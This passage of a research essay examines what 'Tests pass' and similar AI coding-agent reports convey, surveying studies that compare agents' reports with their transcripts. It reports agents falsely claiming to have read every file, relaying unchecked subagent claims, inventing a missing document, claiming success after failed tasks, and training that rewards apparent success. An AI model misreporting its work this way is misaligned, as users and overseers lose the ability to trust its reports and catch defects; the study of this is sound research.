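Case C falls between the stories of Carlos and Maria. An agent that glanced at a tangled function is close to Carlos with his hunch, while one that carefully read three simple lines is closer to Maria with her inventory. Maria didn't look for the watch, which is the check a guest would naturally think of, yet when the inventory was right, almost everyone thought she should answer yes. At a dinner party, at least, people evidently accept a reliable indirect method in place of the obvious check.

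Some of Reuter and Brössel's participants were stricter. Asked to explain their answers, one wrote that Maria "couldn't say for sure without checking her collection". But that participant had been told that the database was wrong, and the need for a check is easier to see when you know it would have caught a mistake. None of these experiments varied the evidence in steps from a hunch up to the departures monitor, so they don't show where careful reading of a moderately complicated function would fall in that range. Kneer's results suggest that whether people approve of a claim will depend on whether they think the evidence justifies believing it. In the hunch version, 20% thought Carlos's belief was justified, and a similar share, 16%, approved of his claim.

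In case D the main agent has the subagent's word. In the nearest story, Jill tells Robert that she is coming to the party and then changes her plans. Robert says that she is there, and 81% of participants thought he was permitted to say so, although he was wrong. People seem to accept someone's word as a good enough basis for a flat statement. But Jill was talking about her own plans, which she knew better than anyone. A subagent that reports on tests may not have run them, so the main agent has more reason to ask how it knows.

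### Confidence and hedging

"Tests pass" is more confident than "The tests should pass", and confidence affects how much people believe a speaker. Pozzi and Mazzarella review experiments in which people preferred speakers who made plain statements over those who added phrases such as "as far as I know". Psychologists call this preference the confidence heuristic.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it. After a mistake, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a confident one. An agent that writes "should" when it has only read the code will therefore be less convincing at first, but after its first failure its user may trust it more than an agent that had sounded certain.

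Pozzi and Mazzarella explain the confidence heuristic by the risk a speaker takes with her reputation. If she commits herself despite that risk, she probably has strong evidence, so it makes sense for listeners to believe her. This explanation fits AI agents poorly if, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot. A user might then respond to an agent's confident report as she would to a confident colleague, although the agent risked nothing by writing it. These experiments don't show whether users do respond this way, because all the speakers were human.

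Listeners can also protect themselves without thinking about rules or reputation. Kneer and Marsili describe ground squirrels, marmots and vervet monkeys that ignore callers who have often raised false alarms. Turri had cited animal studies in support of the knowledge norm, but Kneer and Marsili object that such animals respond only to whether a signal was false, not to whether the signaller had good evidence. A user who knows an agent's record can likewise ignore its reports if they have often been false. But as long as the reports keep turning out true, she can't tell from that record that the agent has been skipping the tests.

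### What readers take "tests pass" to mean

None of these experiments tested what people infer from "Done" or "Tests pass" about the checks an agent has run, so they are only partial evidence of how users read such reports. Except in Degen and colleagues' study, participants learned what evidence the speaker had and then judged the claim, whereas a user sees only the claim and has to guess at the evidence. People who disapprove of unsupported claims presumably expect speakers to avoid them, so the findings plausibly extend to what users infer. Degen and colleagues' listeners did have to guess, and they inferred stronger evidence from a flat statement than from one with "must", but they too were judging everyday remarks by people.

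The norm experiments also didn't test which check people expected a speaker to have made. They suggest that a reader of "Tests pass" expects the agent to have good reasons for saying so, but they don't suggest that the reader expects it to have run all the tests on the finished code.

A fairly simple experiment could settle this. Developers would read a request and a report, and say what they think its writer did first: ran all the tests, ran some of them, read the code, or relied on a message from a subagent. Some would see "Done", others "Tests pass" or "The tests should pass". Telling half of them that a human colleague wrote the report would show whether they expect the same of an agent.

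Research on developers has so far mainly examined what they do with reports. According to Yang and colleagues, developers use progress updates and change summaries to decide what to review, accept or investigate further. A report can therefore determine which parts of the work anyone looks at again. Yang and colleagues treat the accuracy of reports as measurable from the records, and developers' perceptions of it as a separate question.

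Developers' behaviour is not enough to show what they believe about an agent's report. A developer may accept code after reading "Tests pass" without believing that the agent ran the tests, perhaps because they are in a hurry or know that another service will run the tests before release. Baltes and colleagues, whom Yang and colleagues cite, warn against treating acceptance or reliance as a sufficient measure of trust. Developers in a study by Chen and colleagues asked their agents to run the code, show the changes and explain where they had made them. They may not have taken such checks for granted, or they may have wanted to see for themselves. In a study of tools for checking AI-written code, Ferdowsi and colleagues observed one participant relying on a code comment describing behaviour the program did not have.

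Some readers of task reports are language models that developers use to grade agents' work. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that confident closing language can sway these judges. In one project, a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge without making them more accurate. The effect varies with the judge and the trick. In a test of another automated judge, a fixed persuasive answer with nothing about the task won less than 1% of its comparisons.

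## What agents had done when they reported success

Whether "Tests pass" is a good sign that an agent ran the tests depends on what agents do as well as on what listeners expect. Several groups have studied what agents do by comparing their reports with their transcripts. The misreporting rates they found range from about 2% to over 90%, largely because the groups counted different things.

### Claims to have read every file

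Smyth and colleagues used OverclaimBench, a set of five review jobs, to make one of the most detailed comparisons between what agents reported and what they had done. Three jobs were code reviews: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. In the other two, the agent vetted 240 mathematical proofs or turned a software team's backlog into a plan. Twelve models, eight of them proprietary, did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Nothing was broken or missing, and each proprietary model could fit all the files for any one job in its context window.

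The researchers measured coverage leniently, counting a file as touched if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, then compared each report from an incomplete run with the list of files the agent had touched.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
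| Missed files and did not disclose the gap | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and explicitly claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups "misleading", in their narrower sense of the word, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

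Some agents falsely reported that they had read everything. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files but said it had read all 221, "not a sample".

GPT-5.6-terra gave a subtler report, writing that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. A reader would naturally assume that an agent reviewing these files had read them. The judge classed this run as an undisclosed gap because the agent had not explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line, listed how many it had read in each folder, and described the largest unread group as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

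The false claims often concealed real problems. Each job contained between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm set to take no action. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. These comparisons don't show that overclaiming makes an agent miss defects, because the jobs differed in difficulty and admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Reading the right lines made the largest difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% of the rest.

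An agent can read a file and still miss an error in it, which matters for case C. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to sign the proof off, it approved the proof in some runs. In those runs, it restated the flawed step in its correct form, as if the file had contained that version, and said it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues' interpretation is that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. A coding agent could misread a familiar-looking function in the same way and believe that its tests pass.

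The rates from OverclaimBench apply to demanding work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections of files large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against extending the rates to all agent tasks. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. It could still be consistently wrong about what a report claimed, but the count of untouched files did not depend on the judge. More basically, the benchmark measured whether agents read files, not whether they ran tests.

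### How much a claim of full coverage is worth

The table puts an upper limit of 47% on how often these agents were telling the truth when they said they had read every file. Agents made this claim falsely in 409 runs. They touched all the files in 366 other runs, but the researchers did not count how many of those agents also made the claim. If all of them did, 366 of 775 claims were true.

The same figures show how much a user learns from the claim:

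1. Before she reads the report, the odds that the agent covered every file are 366 to 774, or about 0.47 to 1.
2. After she reads a claim of full coverage, the odds are at most 366 to 409, or about 0.89 to 1.
3. The claim has therefore multiplied the odds by at most 1.9.

This figure also equals 100%, the highest possible rate of claiming full coverage among complete runs, divided by 52.8%, the rate among incomplete runs. If only 5% of the incomplete runs had claimed full coverage, the claim could have multiplied the odds that a run was complete by as much as 20. But if only half of the complete runs made the claim, it multiplied those odds by about 0.95, and the user learned almost nothing from it.

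These limits are generous because reading one line of a file counted as covering it. Agents read every distinct line in only 19.3% of runs, about 220. At most 35% of claims like "I read every file in full" were literally true.

The earlier "Tests pass" example used invented figures for how often agents that had only read the code would still write that claim. OverclaimBench measured the corresponding rate for claims about reading, at 52.8%. It would be a mistake to apply that rate directly to tests, because running a suite often takes one command, while reading hundreds of files is slow and tedious.

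The models also differed in how much their explicit claims of full coverage could tell a user. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, so the claim could have multiplied the odds that it had touched every file by up to 10. Claude Sonnet 5 made one in 48 of its 75 incomplete runs, so its claim could have multiplied those odds by at most 1.6. However, Grok-4.6 did not disclose the gap in another 54 incomplete runs, and it touched every file in only 18 runs. A user who took its silence to mean full coverage would have been wrong at least three times out of four.

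### Reviews that used subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether delegation helps by running six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times on the same five jobs. They required the agents to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
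| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed it or left the gap undisclosed | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Using subagents made reviews more thorough, but agents whose reviews were still incomplete disclosed the gap less often. Claims of full coverage were nevertheless more reliable when the agent had used subagents. By the same reasoning as before, at most 55% of these claims were true without subagents and at most 81% with them, mostly because more of the reviews were complete. The claim multiplied the odds that a review was complete by at most 1.7 without subagents and 2.0 with them, so agents were hardly more selective about when they made it.

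The experiment doesn't show how often a main agent checks what its subagents tell it, as case D would require, because it counted a file as touched if any agent had read it. Smyth and colleagues cite some evidence of this problem from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document describing the company's tests of that model. In it, the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". So when this model reports "Tests pass" after delegating a job, it may be repeating a subagent's claim that it hasn't checked.

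An agent can easily avoid giving the wrong impression. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 told the user which parts it had read itself and which it had given to a subagent, and said it had independently verified the subagent's main findings.

According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models also score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Judging by their names, these categories cover reports that overstate what the agent achieved. The report in case C doesn't overstate the result, so it could easily fall outside both.

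### Unfaithful reports in everyday work

Yang and colleagues studied real work instead of tasks set by researchers. They sampled reports from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. One author compared each of 435 reports with the records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful could be much lower, because longer reports contain more claims and so have more chances to include an unfaithful one.

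The records contradicted some unfaithful claims. For example, an agent reported that a project's pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, although the folder listing showed 10. Other claims were only unsupported. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the line of output with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), then reported "All clean." That line didn't show whether the checker had found errors, and a later run found one.

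The 37.24% figure covers both kinds of claim. An unsupported claim may be true, so the figure doesn't show how many reports contained something untrue.

The paper's detailed examples come mainly from a separate group of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the mistake. Of 339 claims classified in that group, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One of these was the agent's report of "Done" after passing 225 tests. The user wanted some merged changes added to an existing pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. The pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent sent the changes to the main copy. The tests had passed, but they couldn't show whether the changes had reached the right place. The user discovered the mistake because the pull request still showed conflicts.

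Another agent had rebuilt a plugin, an add-on for a larger program, and told the user that it "should start normally". It had tested the plugin only with a mock client standing in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. When the user tried the real program, it still hung. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that "should" expressed some doubt, but they count the claim as unfaithful because the agent went on to assure the user that startup would work. They suggest saying that the plugin had passed a test with a mock client and that startup in the real program still needed to be checked.

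One false report closely resembles case C. A user's database was missing tables, so the agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The routine discarded every instruction it received, because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after a restart. The agent had inferred from the code that the calls would create the tables. If the routine had worked, the same sentence, written on the same evidence, would have been true.

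Yang and colleagues don't count a claim as unfaithful merely because a test is missing, which leaves room for good inferences. In one case, an agent reported that `npm install`, a command that installs software packages, had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. According to the records, the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Their automated detector, FaithDetector, flagged it because the agent had not confirmed the result.

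I would be surprised if many programmers agreed with the detector's verdict. The agent could easily have looked for the file but had little reason to doubt that it was there. The same reasoning could excuse an agent in case C if the effects of its repair were as predictable as those of a standard command.

After a user challenged an unfaithful report, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user messages (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of the agent responding and running tools (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. The reports did not cause all of this effort and dissatisfaction, because some of the effort went into finishing or repairing the work, and broken software annoys people even when an agent reports it honestly. The figures also leave out unfaithful reports that nobody noticed.

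The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to share logs from public projects, so their sessions may not represent work inside companies. Yang and colleagues also left some claims unresolved because they could not settle them from the records. They present 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general.

### Reports on failed and impossible tasks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked at what agents say after they have failed. The largest dataset was 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which a program checked whether the agent had made the right changes to a database. Agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures, or 36%, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had completed an action, such as issuing a refund. Advani calls this "false success".

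Agents falsely reported success in close to half of failed airline and retail tasks but only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated user could independently check the result. An agent may be less likely to claim success when the other party can see that it failed. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since the telecom tasks included only 15 false successes and differed from the others in more than one way.

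Advani's 36% is a share of failures and leaves out the 8,146 conversations in which the agents succeeded, so it can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' 37%. If every success ended with a claim of success, about 93% of such claims were true, compared with at most 47% of the claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench. Advani's agents did not use the claim much more selectively, since it multiplied the odds of success by at most 2.8, compared with 1.9 in OverclaimBench. Their claims were true more often mainly because they completed 82% of their tasks, while the agents in OverclaimBench covered every file in only 32% of their runs.

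Advani also examined coding agents built on older models such as GPT-4o. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs in which they had explicitly recorded either success or failure. The figure excludes runs with no recorded status and two types of agent that always recorded success on finishing.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 impossible tasks to agents based on 11 models. The obstacles included broken file readers and documents that did not exist. When the agents could not open the file they needed, between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi-k2) of their answers did not report the failure. In some download tasks, agents wrote the missing document themselves and used it as though they had downloaded it.

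Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. Their definition covers any final report that makes the task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. They also found that strict output formats increased the rate of such reports. This is understandable, because an agent allowed to answer a multiple-choice question only with "B" has little room to add that it couldn't open the file.

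Admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success conflicted with the records. The benchmark calls the nine "unsupported", a word it uses only for reports that the records contradict. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent trained to complete tasks has little to gain from falsely saying that it failed. A user can probably believe an agent that says it hasn't run the tests.

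One of the nine reports is a real example of case B. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

### Why the rates differ

The highest and lowest rates come from studies that measured quite different things. The lowest comes from an analysis of 8,600 sessions, taken from *SWE-chat* and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, while Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports from the same collection. The two results are compatible because the analysis counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. A miscounted list of tasks would make a report unfaithful for Yang and colleagues,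 but it would hardly ever count as severe in the analysis.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real sessions for problems that developers had visibly objected to. Smyth and colleagues cite the paper's finding that 22.58% of these problems involved inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work. This figure doesn't measure how often agents' reports were inaccurate. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations in this category. If those were all the annotations in the category, and each came from a different session, developers objected to an inaccurate report in about 6% of sessions. This estimate leaves out false reports that developers believed.

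| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of 8,600 sessions | Severe overselling | *SWE-chat* sessions | 1.8% |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Inaccurate self-reports that developers objected to | Problems that developers objected to | 22.58% |
| Advani | Claims of a completed action | Failed customer-service tasks | 36% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled reports | 37.24% |
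| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit claims of full coverage | Incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | No report of the failure | Tasks with an unreadable file | 27.5–97.5% |

The difficulty of the work and the pressure on the agent also affect the rates. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents under neutral instructions with agents under pressure, such as a warning that an honest report would be penalized immediately, and found more deception under pressure in all three of its task types. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that the agents he works with frequently oversell their work. He adds that he often gives them hard tasks whose results are not trivial to check, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible than in typical use.

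A user therefore can't treat any of these rates as the chance that a report she receives is wrong. To estimate that chance, she needs to know how often agents succeed at jobs like hers, and how often they claim success both when they succeed and when they fail. If she asks for small, routine repairs, "Done" may nearly always be true because the agent rarely fails at them, even if it also writes "Done" after most of its failures.

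### How training may encourage overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. If a grader sees only the agent's summary, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have finished. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only on longer, more tedious jobs. Their experiment did not test either explanation.

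An older case supports the first. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The remedy evidently did not solve the problem for long reviews, but this doesn't prove that it failed, since the models might have done worse without it and the reviews, unlike the training tasks, were possible to complete.

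### Whether anyone has counted case C

None of these studies gives a rate for case C, in which the agent's report is true and the agent believes it but has not made the obvious check. Most could not have measured this rate. Advani counted false success only among failed tasks, and Guo and colleagues made success impossible. Tang and colleagues relied on developers' objections, and developers seldom object to a true report.

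Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming comes closer because it can apply to reports on sound work. But the agent in case C just wrote "Tests pass", so by that definition it overclaimed only if those words assert that someone ran the tests.

Yang and colleagues' figure may include some reports like the one in case C. If the agent had read a simple function carefully, they would probably call its report faithful under their rule about missing tests. If it had only glanced at a complicated one, they could call the report unfaithful for claiming more than the records established, even if the tests would have passed. They did not publish a separate count of unsupported claims that were true.

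The analysis of 8,600 sessions used a stricter standard. Under its instructions, the judge treats "tests pass" as unsupported if the transcript contains no test run, even if nothing suggests a failure. By that standard, the report in case C would probably count as overselling. However, the published rate of 1.8% covers only severe cases, and the instructions generally exclude honest mistakes by an agent that had some basis for its claim. Reading the code carefully would provide such a basis, so the rate would exclude most reports like the one in case C.

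Advani describes work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which an agent produces the right final state but breaks the required procedure, for instance by skipping a policy check. They found such violations in 27% to 78% of the successes recorded by a customer-service benchmark. A correct outcome with a skipped check resembles case C, but the figures also include other violations, such as fabricated communications, and they measure what agents did, not what their reports led users to believe.

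In one experiment reported in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts that coding agents delivered were correct, but the agents misreported facts in 16 responses and went beyond their authorised scope in 11 others. A test that scored only the verdicts would have missed these failures. It would also miss the skipped check in case C, where the agent doesn't misreport any facts.

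*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) may have the most suitable design for counting case C. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, includes repairs that an agent can make but cannot test, for example because it can't read the test files. The agent is supposed to save its repair and mark it as unverified. The researchers score this separately from whether the repair passes the tests, so they can identify an agent that delivers working code but wrongly marks it as verified. Unlike these agents, the agent in case C could have run the tests. The benchmark also does not measure what agents believe.

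Researchers could count case C more directly with transcripts that already exist. They would collect reports that say "Tests pass" but have no test run in the record, then run the suite on the code as the agent delivered it. The share that passed would measure how well reading the code substitutes for running the tests, and they could calculate it separately for short and tangled functions. To test belief, they could let the agent choose, before it sent its report, between running the suite for a small penalty and accepting a large penalty if a test later failed. An agent that declined the run would at least be acting as though it believed its report.
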